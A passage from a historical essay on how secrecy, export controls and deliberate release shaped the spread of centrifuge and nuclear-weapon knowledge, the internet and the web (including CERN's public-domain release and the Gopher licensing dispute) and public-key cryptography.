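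Kemp is in effect claiming that lead times have shrunk, because a typical country can now develop centrifuges independently much sooner. If Pakistan could have developed its own centrifuges by, say, 1985, then Khan's theft saved it only the years between its actual success and 1985. Perfect security in the Netherlands would have delayed Pakistan by only those years.

But those years could have been valuable, and Kemp's evidence doesn't show that they were few. A country can acquire centrifuges without having a plant large enough to supply a weapons programme. The countries that succeeded on their own may also have been better prepared than those that bought from Khan, who would have found few customers if every government could easily develop centrifuges itself. Libya had plenty of money and bought many parts, but still failed. So controls probably stop fewer determined and capable countries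 than their supporters once believed, but still slow weaker ones.

LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a sympathetic discussion of Kemp's article, says that this question has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945 and that one article is unlikely to resolve it. However, if 14 countries could get centrifuges, as Kemp counts, but fewer have nuclear weapons, scarcity of technology cannot be the only reason the others have none.

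### Three physicists and a journalist

A country that could not steal a weapon design might still work one out from published material. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California set up what became known as the Nth Country Experiment to see how difficult this would be for the next country to try. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, and China was about to join them.

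The laboratory hired young physicists with new doctorates and no experience of nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one using only public sources. Three people took part, but one left early and the other two did most of the work. When they described an experiment they wanted to perform, specialists at the laboratory told them what the result would have been. By 1967, after about three person-years of effort, they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

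The experiment showed that competent physicists could learn enough from libraries to design a weapon on paper, without a famous scientist or a spy. This mattered because many people had assumed that the design was the great secret. It also suggested that classifying the remaining details would give less protection than officials hoped.

But nobody built the device or produced any material for it, so the experiment left out the industrial work that had accounted for most of the Manhattan Project's cost. The physicists also received reliable answers to their questions from people who had tested real weapons, whereas another country would have had to do the experiments itself and might have got them wrong. Their success also depended partly on earlier government releases. The public literature of 1964 included the Smyth Report and many of the papers from Geneva, which had already made rediscovery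 happen sooner.

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance, and had read unclassified sources, visited weapons plants and talked to people who worked on the subject. The government nevertheless argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge forbade the magazine to publish it.

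Such an order is a prior restraint, which stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the government must show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, and similar restrictions on AI research would face the same test. The *Progressive* case might have decided whether the born-secret doctrine can pass this test, but in September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another writer containing similar information. The government dropped the case, the appeal court dismissed it as moot, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

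Morland described a principle of the hydrogen bomb, but he did not produce a design that an engineer could follow. He had help from interviews, and he corrected part of his account after publishing it. A country would need a working fission bomb, and the industry behind it, before it could do much with the idea. His case therefore does not prove, as people often claim, that anyone could find the secret of the hydrogen bomb in a library.

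The case did show that the government could draw attention to a secret by defending it. Most readers could not have judged whether Morland was right, but they could infer from the lawsuit that officials thought he was close. Soviet readers had gotten a similar hint from the censored sentence in the Smyth Report. No higher court ruled on the doctrine, so nobody knows whether the government could enforce it against another writer like Morland. In December 1980 a congressional committee returned to the issue in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, which covered Restricted Data, secret patents and academic research on cryptography.

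### What the documents leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that published information conveys less than the Nth Country Experiment suggests. They interviewed people from the American weapons laboratories about their work. Designers relied on computer programs and a large store of records, but also on judgement about when to trust a calculation and which small changes might matter. New designers learned this judgement over years of working with experienced ones, and much of it was never in a manual.

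MacKenzie and Spinardi also found that most later weapons programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project. If building a bomb depended mainly on information, each new country should have been quicker than the last, because more information was available. Even the Soviet programme, which had a stolen design, had to check and redo a great deal of work. MacKenzie and Spinardi inferred that each country had partly to reinvent the bomb. They concluded that if designers everywhere stopped work for long enough, their skill would be lost when they died, and nuclear weapons would become to some extent uninvented.

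MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews are good evidence that experienced designers have skills that outsiders lack. Their comparison of dates is weaker evidence. Few later governments could match the rate at which the United States spent money on the Manhattan Project, so a later programme could have taken longer simply because it was smaller. Britain also fits their argument poorly. Several of its leading scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought home some of the tacit knowledge, but Britain still needed more than five years, much of which it spent building factories and reactors. MacKenzie and Spinardi could reply that a few people's experience is not the same as a trained organisation. That is true, but it is then hard to separate the effect of lost skill from that of a lack of industry.

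The paper is also compatible with the result at Livermore, because maintaining advanced and very reliable weapons takes finer judgement than getting one crude device to work. Tacit knowledge probably matters most for the factory work that the Nth Country Experiment omitted. If so, a leaked document saves an outsider less work than its contents suggest, and an experienced engineer who leaves, as Khan did, saves them more.

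### Why only nine?

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with fifteen, twenty or twenty-five nuclear powers. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed its weapons. South Africa built a small arsenal but dismantled it. Mark and Scher, who give the same total, suggest that American secrecy law may have indirectly helped keep the number low, but several other explanations have better support.

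The traditional explanation is that fissile material is scarce. This remains convincing for terrorists and other small groups, who cannot build an enrichment plant and have so far failed to obtain a bomb by other means. It is much less convincing for industrial countries such as Japan, which has both enrichment and reprocessing technology. Kemp's history suggests that many less advanced countries could also produce the material if they were willing to spend the time and risk discovery.

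Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty credit it with keeping the number of nuclear powers in single digits. Its effect is hard to measure because countries chose whether to join. A conference memo from the Stanton Foundation discusses statistical work by Way and Sasikumar, who concluded that countries facing security threats were unlikely to sign and countries that needed energy were likely to. If so, many members might have stayed without weapons anyway. The memo argues, however, that this pattern does not match the history of several advanced nuclear states. The treaty also failed to restrain some members. North Korea, for example, joined in 1985 while secretly building a reactor suited to making plutonium. But the treaty gave inspectors a legal right to look and made cheating a recognisable offence that other governments could punish.

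Alliances and pressure from the superpowers better explain restraint among the countries that were most able to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry and dangerous neighbours, but they also had American protection, and the United States could threaten to withdraw its support. An H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) forum on recent historical research describes the United States and the Soviet Union as colluding against proliferation because each preferred allies that depended on it. This explanation implies that restraint could weaken if the protection does, and the Quincy Institute argues that cooperation among the nuclear superpowers has already faltered.

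Finally, most governments seem never to have wanted the bomb enough to try for it. Miller's 28 countries with nuclear energy programmes but no weapons programme include Finland, Sweden and Ukraine, none of which had an especially safe location. Four of the 28 considered the option but went no further. Lack of demand probably explains why most non-nuclear states have no weapons, including many that could have built them long ago.

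By Miller's count, 17 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954, and ten of them had not acquired any by 2017. The reasons they stopped or stalled include American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, war in Iraq, and Libya's decision to trade its programme for better relations with the West. These governments wanted a weapon, but outsiders made it slow, costly or dangerous to get one. A few of the ten might well have succeeded if suppliers had sold them whatever they asked for.

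## The internet and the web, 1969–1995: how a research network became public

Governments that exported nuclear reactors kept some control over them for decades. The American agencies that funded the internet kept much less control over its technology, mostly because they published it and gave away software that used it. The internet is therefore a popular example of deliberate release. The World Wide Web is an even clearer one, because its owner, the European physics laboratory CERN, gave up its rights to the software in 1993. But most of the people who made these decisions were solving smaller problems, and few were asking whether the public should have a global network.

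### A closed network with open documents

In 1969 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, linked computers at four research sites in California and Utah. It built this network, the ARPANET, so that the researchers it funded could share expensive machines. A site needed the agency's approval to join, and usually needed a defence contract to get it. In 1979 only about 15 of the roughly 120 computer science departments in American universities had a connection. In 1981 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, began funding a cheaper network for the other departments, and ARPA agreed to exchange traffic with it.

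ARPA was much less strict about information. In April 1969 Steve Crocker, a graduate student in Los Angeles, started a series of memos about protocols, the rules that computers follow when they exchange data. He called them Requests for Comments to avoid seeming to give orders, and they became freely available outside the network too. In 1974 Vint Cerf of Stanford and Robert Kahn of ARPA published a design in an engineering journal for connecting different kinds of networks, such as radio and satellite networks, without rebuilding any of them. Their design developed into TCP/IP.

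An open protocol weakens central control because nobody needs permission to use it. Two universities that both ran TCP/IP could rent a telephone line, connect their computers and exchange data without telling ARPA. If one of them was also connected to a third network whose operators agreed to pass messages along, the other could reach that network too. ARPA could refuse to carry their traffic on its own lines, but it couldn't stop them from building more lines. If the protocol had been secret, or had depended on a central switch that ARPA owned, every newcomer would have had to apply. Somebody still had to hand out addresses so that no two computers used the same one, but for most of this period that was a clerical job.

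Sites that wanted to use the published TCP/IP design still had to do a lot of programming. In 1980 ARPA began paying the University of California at Berkeley to improve its version of Unix, an operating system from AT&T. Bill Joy and his colleagues built TCP/IP into it, and Berkeley released it in August 1983. Universities with an AT&T licence could get it for a modest fee, so departments that had never worked for the military got working network software with their operating system. The Berkeley release probably did as much to spread TCP/IP as publishing the design did.

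The ARPANET still used an older protocol. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency, which had run the network since 1975, required every computer on it to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. Lee writes in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* that the reason was to allow interchange with other networks around the world. Many sites were slow to prepare, and the managers briefly switched off the old protocol twice in 1982 to show that they would enforce the change.

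The added connections also gave more strangers access to the network, and home computers with modems were making it easier to break in. Later in 1983 the Defense Communications Agency moved the military sites to a separate network, MILNET, which took 68 of the ARPANET's 113 nodes. The two networks could still exchange e-mail, but the agency could restrict other traffic between them. The military then had less reason to worry about who joined the ARPANET, because the sites it most wanted to protect were on MILNET.

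ARPA had therefore released TCP/IP deliberately, by publishing its design and paying for the software. It did so to help its own researchers and the armed forces, and the government didn't expect the rest of the world to adopt it. From 1990 federal agencies were supposed to buy equipment that followed OSI, a rival set of international standards. Most users ignored OSI because TCP/IP already worked and cost little or nothing.

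### Who could use the backbone?

NSF started a network, NSFNET, in 1985 to connect researchers to supercomputers. NSF required the network to use TCP/IP, and universities that took NSF money for a connection had to let all qualified people on campus use it. In 1987 NSF chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to run a faster national backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The backbone became the main long-distance route for American internet traffic, and the ARPANET shut down in 1990.

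Because taxpayers paid for the backbone, NSF's acceptable-use policy allowed traffic that supported open research and education, including open scholarly work by companies' research staff, and generally ruled out business for profit. The policy was awkward to enforce because it depended on the purpose of a message, which Merit could not see from the data, and the same company might send both permitted and forbidden messages. According to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, commercial networks exchanged traffic through NSFNET as far as the policy allowed, then set up their own exchange in 1991 to do so directly.

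The policy change is hard to date. NSF's website said that it began allowing commercial traffic in March 1991, but a version of the policy from June 1992 still contained the restrictions. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, said that significant changes came in both 1991 and 1992. In 1992 Congress also passed a law, sponsored by Representative Rick Boucher, that let NSF support networks carrying other traffic if the additional traffic would make them more useful for research and education.

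According to Living Internet's *Merit's History*, the backbone carried 19 billion packets in September 1992, and traffic was growing by about 11% a month, fast enough to double in under seven months. The backbone connected more than 6,000 networks, a third of them outside the United States.

Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, distinguished commercialization from privatization, according to a 1990 workshop report available from the RFC Editor. Commercialization meant letting companies use the internet and provide services on it, while privatization meant that the government would stop providing or subsidising the network. NSF could have commercialized the network without privatizing it, for example by charging companies to use its backbone.

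Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019) describes how NSF replaced its backbone with interconnected private networks and a separate research network. NSF published a draft plan for comment in 1992 and asked for bids in May 1993. Early in 1994 it chose Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore to provide the access points where private networks would meet, and MCI to run a small, very fast network for research. Merit and the University of Southern California would keep track of routes between the networks. Merit also got an extension to run the old backbone during the move, and NSF retired it in April 1995.

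### A planned exit

The handover was planned, but it is less clear that NSF planned to create a commercial internet. *A Brief History of the Internet*, by Barry Leiner and several others who helped build the internet, claims that this was the plan. NSF encouraged regional networks to find commercial customers but kept commercial traffic off the national backbone, which gave companies a reason to build their own long-distance networks. The history calls this result "predictable (and intended)", but participants writing after a success may remember more intention than there was.

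The economist Shane Greenstein, in *How the Internet Became Commercial* (2015), also credits NSF officials with careful planning, but for the narrower aim of serving universities without running a network forever. Nobody in charge forecast the boom that followed. In *Inventing the Internet* (1999), the historian Janet Abbate shows that each owner acted for its own reasons, and notes that privatization would free NSF from separating academic from commercial traffic. Greenstein and Abbate seem closer to the truth. NSF deliberately gave up running the backbone, and the acceptable-use policy, which it was struggling to enforce, ended with the network it covered.

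So the policy's end was partly a lapse of control, but NSF had a replacement working before it turned off the old system. That made the change much more orderly than the end of English press licensing in 1695, when Parliament had not agreed on a replacement.

Keeping the restriction would probably not have kept the public out for long. Companies could already buy connections from private networks that had no such restriction, and since 1991 those networks had been able to reach each other without NSFNET. Government decisions in the 1980s mattered more. Without free protocols and a subsidised backbone, the public would still have got computer networks of some kind, as the French already had with Minitel, but they might have been incompatible with each other and controlled by telephone companies.

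### CERN gives up its rights

The web is a system of linked documents that runs on the internet. Tim Berners-Lee, a British programmer at CERN, proposed it in 1989 and developed it with a small team. Its main parts were a format for pages, a protocol for fetching them, and software that used both.

CERN considered charging for the web software. iRights.info's *The World Wide Web* reports that managers circulated an estimated price of 100 to 200 Swiss francs per package, but there were so few users that the fees would not have covered the cost of collecting them. In August 1991 Berners-Lee announced that anyone could download the software free of charge. This made the web available but did not settle who owned it, and CERN could still have introduced fees later.

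Robert Cailliau, Tim Berners-Lee's first collaborator on the web, describes the choice in *Twenty years of a free and open www*. In 1992 universities were increasingly patenting inventions and selling licences. CERN could have charged a royalty on every installation, or Cailliau and Berners-Lee could have tried to buy the rights for a lump sum and start a company. Cailliau at first leaned towards starting a company. But they had a set of standards and a few unimpressive programs, and they would have been competing with established information services on a network that hardly anyone outside universities had heard of. They decided they would rather make something useful than get rich, and asked CERN to release the software.

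Berners-Lee had considered a GNU licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to pass on the same freedoms. According to iRights.info, CERN chose the public domain because it worried that large companies would avoid the web if using it carried any legal risk. Cailliau then spent about six months working with CERN's lawyers, who had never handled such a case, and he needed the signatures of at least two directors.

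Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber signed CERN's declaration on 30 April 1993. In it, CERN gave up all its intellectual property rights in the web code and allowed anyone to use, copy, modify and distribute it. *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain* (Berners-Lee, 1993) lists the software covered as a basic browser, a server program and a library of common code. The stated aim was to promote compatibility and common standards. Programmers who started from the same code would not have to rewrite it and make incompatible mistakes.

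CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to the laboratory's founding convention of 1953, which requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. According to the magazine, CERN would do the same again even if it knew how important the web would become. The convention surely made the request easier to grant, but it can't be the whole explanation, because CERN had also drawn up a price list. The declaration also stated that it set no precedent for other CERN software. Without two employees who wanted the web to be free and were willing to spend months on the paperwork, CERN might well have kept its rights, if only out of inertia.

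### What Minnesota charged for

In early 1993 the web was much less popular than Gopher, a University of Minnesota system that let people find documents through menus. According to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016), a university committee disliked the program and banned its developers from working on it. One of them, Paul Lindner, put it online anyway in April 1991. This was close to a leak, although the director of the computer centre supported the developers. The university lifted the ban once people around the country started asking for new versions.

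By February 1993 the University of Minnesota wanted to recover some of the money it had spent on Gopher. Johnson (1993), who managed networks at the University of Oregon, began a thread titled *gopher licensing* on Usenet, a public discussion system. He accepted that commercial users should contribute, but worried that Minnesota might claim to own the protocol itself. Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, replied that Minnesota wanted fees only for commercial use of the code it had written, and that anyone who wrote their own version could do what they liked with it. Lindner admitted that no lawyers had really looked at the policy, and added that greed would kill Gopher.

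John Franks, a mathematician at Northwestern University, called McCahill's answer very reasonable. When he saw the actual terms two weeks later, he complained in *FYI* (Franks, 1993) that scholarly journals could not afford 7.5% of their gross receipts plus $5,000 a year, and he called the situation a golden opportunity for the web. On 13 March, Lewis (1993), in *FREE gopher server perl script*, posted a simple substitute for the University of Minnesota's server program that he had written in a morning.

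Lewis's script shows that the fee by itself was not a serious barrier, since the protocol was public and outsiders could replace the basic server within days. But the fee damaged trust. Other people had contributed code to Gopher for nothing, and one of them asked in the February thread whether he would have to buy his own work back. In Meshed Insights' *WWW* (2013), the writer recalls that while he was at IBM, his project chose the web partly because running a Gopher server might have required a licence.

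Cailliau says Gopher's example discouraged CERN from charging, because use of Gopher stagnated after the university asked for royalties. The dates fit this only loosely, because if his legal work took six months, he began it around October 1992, well before the Usenet argument. Gopher's troubles probably strengthened a decision he and Berners-Lee had already made. They may also have made it more urgent, because web users were now anxious about CERN's intentions. Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today* quotes Berners-Lee recalling that people accosted him in corridors at technical meetings that year.

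### Did the fee decide the contest?

The available counts suggest that Gopher did not stagnate in 1993. In May the University of Minnesota's *Computer and Information Services Newsletter* (1993) reported more than 1,250 Gopher servers, about eighteen times the web's total. It also reported that an associate provost had praised the software at the annual Gopher conference for democratising access to information. Users had learned the licence terms a month before the conference.

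| Date | Gopher | Web | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1993 | – | 0.002% of backbone packets, 127th largest source of traffic | Lee |
| May 1993 | Over 1,250 servers | Over 70 servers | University of Minnesota; Berners-Lee |
| September 1993 | 10th largest source of traffic | 16th largest | Lee |
| Late 1993 | – | Over 500 servers | CERN |
| April 1994 | 6,958 servers | – | Lee |
| Mid-1994 | Growth slows, and traffic soon falls | Growth pulls far ahead | Lee |

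By these figures, the number of Gopher servers grew by about 17% a month in the year after the fee, and the number of web servers by roughly 30%. Gopher traffic rose by 997% in 1993 and web traffic by 341,634%, though the web started from almost nothing. Lee warns that traffic figures also overstate use of the web, because one page with several pictures counts as several objects.

The fee may still have hurt Gopher in a way that took a year to appear, because organisations that already had a Gopher server had little reason to remove it at once. But several other things changed at the same time, and the most important was probably Mosaic, an easy-to-use browser from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois that showed pictures alongside text. It came out early in 1993, before CERN's declaration, and the web's share of backbone packets rose more than a hundredfold between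 January and June. Mosaic could also read Gopher menus, so people could switch to it without losing access to Gopher. Faster modems then made the wait for pictures bearable.

Lee thinks technical quality is too simple an explanation for the web's success over Gopher, because programmers could have improved Gopher if enough of them had wanted to. He points to the prestige of the institutions behind the web and Mosaic, favourable press coverage, and the Gopher team's tendency to keep development in-house. The team never had more than six core members, who also had to answer the university's help line. In his view, Gopher's licensing fee mattered mainly because it drove away developers who might have helped. He also notes that Mosaic was in some respects a commercial product, so users evidently did not reject all licensed software.

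According to CERN's own timeline, the declaration had an immediate effect on the web's spread. In *30 years of a free and open Web* (Dinmore, 2023), Hoogland goes further and calls the release the source of the web's success, apart from the web itself. He signed the declaration, so he is hardly neutral, and nobody can separate its effect from Mosaic's because the two came within months of each other. The release most likely mattered because it reassured programmers and companies that the web would stay free just when Gopher's users were losing that assurance.

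If CERN had insisted on a royalty, the public would probably have waited at most an extra year or two for something similar. Gopher was already in use, and others could have written free software for the web's published protocol, as Lewis did for Gopher's. CERN's decision had less influence on the timing than on which system people used and whether anyone could charge them for using it.

### Uses that nobody had agreed to

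CERN soon found that, because its code was in the public domain, a company could change it and sell a closed version. CERN's *Licensing the Web* explains that François Flückiger, who took over the technical team when Berners-Lee left in 1994, put the next version under a licence instead. Anyone could still use and modify it for free, but CERN kept the copyright to secure credit and protect users' rights. CERN could set new terms only for later releases, so the 1993 version remained in the public domain.

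The internet's designers had overlooked a more serious risk, that a program could spread itself across the network. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It guessed weak passwords, used connections between machines that didn't require a password, and exploited mistakes in two common programs, one for e-mail and one for looking up users. To limit repeat infections, the program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris made it ignore the result one time in seven in case administrators faked an infection to keep it out. Copies piled up until computers became too slow to use. People estimated that it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 machines on the internet, though this was little more than a guess.

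The worm attacked computers running Berkeley Unix, which ARPA had funded and which had brought TCP/IP into universities. A flaw in one widely copied program now existed on thousands of computers, and an attacker could reach them all overnight through the network.

Three months earlier David Clark, one of the network's leading engineers, had published a paper on the design goals of the internet protocols. The goals included surviving the loss of equipment, supporting many kinds of network and making it easy to attach a computer, but not security against hostile users. Cerf later recalled working with the National Security Agency in the 1970s on a secure version of the network, which he could not share because the technology was classified. The ordinary network's main protection had been that ARPA knew roughly who was on it. Every step that let more people join weakened this protection, and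 nobody had designed a replacement.

ARPA's managers agreed to share the protocols, but that doesn't mean they agreed to what people did with them. They had not considered self-copying programs or planned for people to send encryption software abroad over the network despite export controls. This weakens deliberate release as a justification, even where it is an accurate account of the history. A decision to share shows that the holders wanted outsiders to have the technology for the purposes the holders had in mind, which were mostly research among people who knew each other.

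Within weeks of the worm, ARPA paid for an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University to help sites deal with future attacks. A court convicted Morris in 1990 and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. Administrators could repair the programs he had exploited, but by then too many independent networks depended on TCP/IP for anyone to withdraw it and substitute a safer design.

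## Cryptography, 1970–2000: secret invention, public rediscovery and export controls

Vint Cerf could not share his secure version of the internet in the 1970s because governments still kept most advanced cryptography, the science of secret communication, to themselves. By then British government mathematicians had found a way for two strangers to communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret. They told nobody outside the intelligence world, and American academics published the same ideas a few years later. The British papers are dated, so we can measure how long the rediscovery took, which is rarely possible. The American government then spent more than twenty years trying to slow the spread of strong encryption.

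### Agreeing on a secret in public

In traditional cryptography, the sender and the receiver share a key, a secret number that scrambles and unscrambles their messages. Somebody has to deliver the key safely beforehand, for example by courier. This becomes impractical in a large network because every pair of users needs its own key, so a thousand users would need 499,500. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, pointed out that business people often deal with strangers and can't wait for a courier. They proposed a way for two people to agree on a secret key even while an eavesdropper listens to the whole exchange.

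Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the prime number 29 and the base 2. Alice secretly picks 5, calculates 2⁵ = 32, divides by 29 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 3. Bob secretly picks 12, calculates 2¹² = 4,096 and sends Alice the remainder, which is 7. Alice raises Bob's 7 to the power of her secret number and gets 16,807, which leaves a remainder of 16. Bob raises Alice's 3 to the power of his and gets 531,441, which also leaves 16. Both have found the remainder of 2 raised to the power 5 × 12, so they get the same answer and can use it as their key.

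The eavesdropper has heard 29, 2, 3 and 7. To find the key, she has to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 29, which is easy with numbers this small. Diffie and Hellman calculated that with a prime of 200 binary digits, Alice and Bob would need at most 400 multiplications for each step, while the eavesdropper would need about 10³⁰ operations by the best method they knew. Mathematicians have since found faster methods, so modern systems use much longer primes. Nobody has proved that a very fast method doesn't exist.

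Diffie and Hellman also proposed public-key encryption, but did not have a practical system for it. Bob would publish a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message to him, and keep secret a private key that decrypts it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised the best-known system, RSA, in 1977. Bob multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, *N*, along with a number *e*. Alice turns her message into a number, raises it to the power *e* and sends the remainder after dividing by *N*. Bob can reverse this because he knows the two primes, but as far as anyone knows, an eavesdropper would have to find them by factoring *N*. Bob can also sign a document with his private key, and anyone can check the signature with his public key.

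### Invented twice

In early 1969 the British military asked James Ellis, a cryptographer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, to look for cheaper ways to distribute keys. According to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), senior officers expected every soldier to carry a radio before long. Ellis had assumed, like everyone else, that secure communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear mostly noise, even though the caller had no key.

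In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalled that he thought of applying this to ordinary encryption in bed one night and proved in a few minutes that it was possible. His proof used three enormous look-up tables, which an eavesdropper may also have. The receiver picks a random number *k*, looks up the matching *x* in the first table and sends it. The sender looks up *x* and the message in the second table and sends back the result. The receiver looks up that result and *k* in the third table to find the message. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from *x* to *k*.

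Nobody could build such tables, and GCHQ's mathematicians spent more than three years looking for a formula to do the same job. In September 1973 the agency hired Clifford Cocks, who had just studied number theory at Cambridge. About six weeks later his mentor mentioned Ellis's idea as a curiosity, and Cocks solved the problem in half an hour. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes what is essentially RSA, with *e* equal to *N*. Cocks's old school friend Malcolm Williamson thought the method was too good to be true and spent five hours at home looking for a mistake. He came up with a different method instead, which he wrote up that January in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974). He later simplified it into the exchange that Alice and Bob used above.

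| Idea | Written up at GCHQ | Public | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption that relies on factoring | 20 November 1973 (Cocks) | 4 April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange using powers | 21 January 1974, simplified 10 August 1976 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 2 years 10 months for the early version, 3 months for the simple one |

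The lag for key exchange is uncertain because Williamson was slow to write down the simple version. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove the method secure. The journal had received Diffie and Hellman's manuscript ten weeks before he finished this note, although Ellis says Williamson had thought of the method much earlier. The six-year lag could also be slightly overstated, because Diffie and Hellman had presented parts of their work in June 1975.

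The academics got no help from GCHQ. Even its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen classified material. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had independently found a less efficient way to agree on a key in public, and Hellman told Communications of the ACM that the Diffie-Hellman key exchange should bear Merkle's name too. At least three people or groups therefore had the basic idea within about six years, which is good evidence that it would not have stayed secret for long. Rivest and his colleagues, however, were following up Diffie and Hellman's published proposal, and would probably have made their discovery later without it.

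### Twenty-one years of guarding a public idea

GCHQ kept its secret for nearly 28 years after Ellis's first paper, although for the last 21 of them anyone could read about the technique in a library. In *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*, posted to a mailing list on 16 December 1997, Gutmann (1997) reported that a paper by Ellis, who had died the month before, had appeared on a British government website. Cocks gave a public talk two days after the post.

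The secret did reach a few outsiders. Diffie heard a rumour, probably through the NSA, and visited Ellis in 1982. Ellis was reluctant to talk but told him "you people did much more with it than we did". GCHQ's managers considered publishing in 1984, but according to Singh they gave up during the uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer. They changed their policy when Cocks was about to give a conference paper on RSA and might have had to lie if asked whether he had invented it.

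By the lead-time rule, GCHQ had a lead of roughly three to six years over American academics, and better security could not have lengthened it. The lead was of little practical use. Computers were so slow that Williamson estimated it would take five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key, and GCHQ didn't use the ideas at the time. Secrecy also kept the ideas from other governments, but their computers were slow too. Williamson wanted to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers overruled him. In 1996 the company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million.

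### Pressure on the academics

The NSA was already influencing the encryption that American companies could buy. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a traditional cipher for banks and unclassified government data. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen part of the design but tried to persuade it to shorten the key from 64 binary digits, or bits, to 48. They compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so breaking a 56-bit key by trial and error takes 256 times as much work as breaking a 48-bit key, and 1/256 as much as breaking a 64-bit key. Critics thought a machine costing about $9 million could break a 56-bit key this way.

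Public-key cryptography was harder to influence because the NSA had no part in its design. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing on cryptography might require a licence under arms export rules, and did not mention his employer. According to the NSA's history, he acted on his own. Journalists soon discovered where he worked, and many researchers took the letter as a threat from the agency.

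In *Keeping Secrets*, Corrigan-Gibbs writes that Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer whether he could present new work at Cornell University that October. The lawyer thought it was legal and said Stanford would defend him, but warned that Hellman would have to serve any jail sentence himself. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman spoke in place of his students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, who stood beside him on the stage. By then it was late to stop the ideas from spreading, since *Scientific American* had described RSA in August and 7,000 people asked MIT for the technical report.

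The government also used a 1951 law to keep inventions secret. George Davida applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977, and six months later he received an order under that law forbidding him to disclose how it worked, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Officials withdrew the order after protests. The NSA also wanted a say in which research NSF funded, but NSF let it comment only on technical merit. NSA reviewers had seen Rivest's grant application and returned it without comment, because its wording was too general for them to notice the threat.

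Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA the month of Meyer's letter, first sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act. His staff drafted a bill that would have let a board restrict sensitive cryptography work for up to five years, with prison for violators. Congress and President Carter were more interested in loosening military control over commerce, and the bill never became law. Some NSA officials had preferred to do nothing, because a public argument might prompt other governments to buy better encryption.

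Inman then tried persuasion. At Berkeley he argued with hostile professors for an hour, until the vice chancellor asked them how they would solve the problem if Inman were telling the truth. With NSF money, the American Council on Education organised a group of academics and officials, who agreed on a voluntary system. Researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication, and a five-member board, with a minority from the NSA, would consider disputes. Even Hellman voted for the system, but Davida opposed any controls.

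The reviewers asked for few changes, and most were easy to make. In one case the NSA helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted. The system lasted about a decade. Inman later recalled that it broke down as people found more uses for cryptography. Voluntary withholding had worked better for the American physicists of 1940, who faced a war and mostly published in one journal. The cryptographers faced no such emergency, and the most important ideas were already public when the reviews began.

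### Encryption as a munition

Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but exporting it required a licence because the government kept encryption on the same list as weapons. These export rules became the government's main way of controlling encryption. Software companies disliked making separate domestic and export versions of a product, so they often sold everyone the weaker export version or left encryption out. In the early 1990s they could easily get permission to export 40-bit encryption. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

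In 1994 the State Department allowed the engineer Phil Karn to export a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers, but refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code. Foreigners could type in the code from the book, so the ban on the disk put them at little disadvantage. The NSA's history cites a study from March 1994 that counted 1,952 cryptographic products in 33 countries. Computerwoche reports that much research and development moved abroad, and that in 1997 RSA acquired a Japanese company that was not subject to the American export rules.

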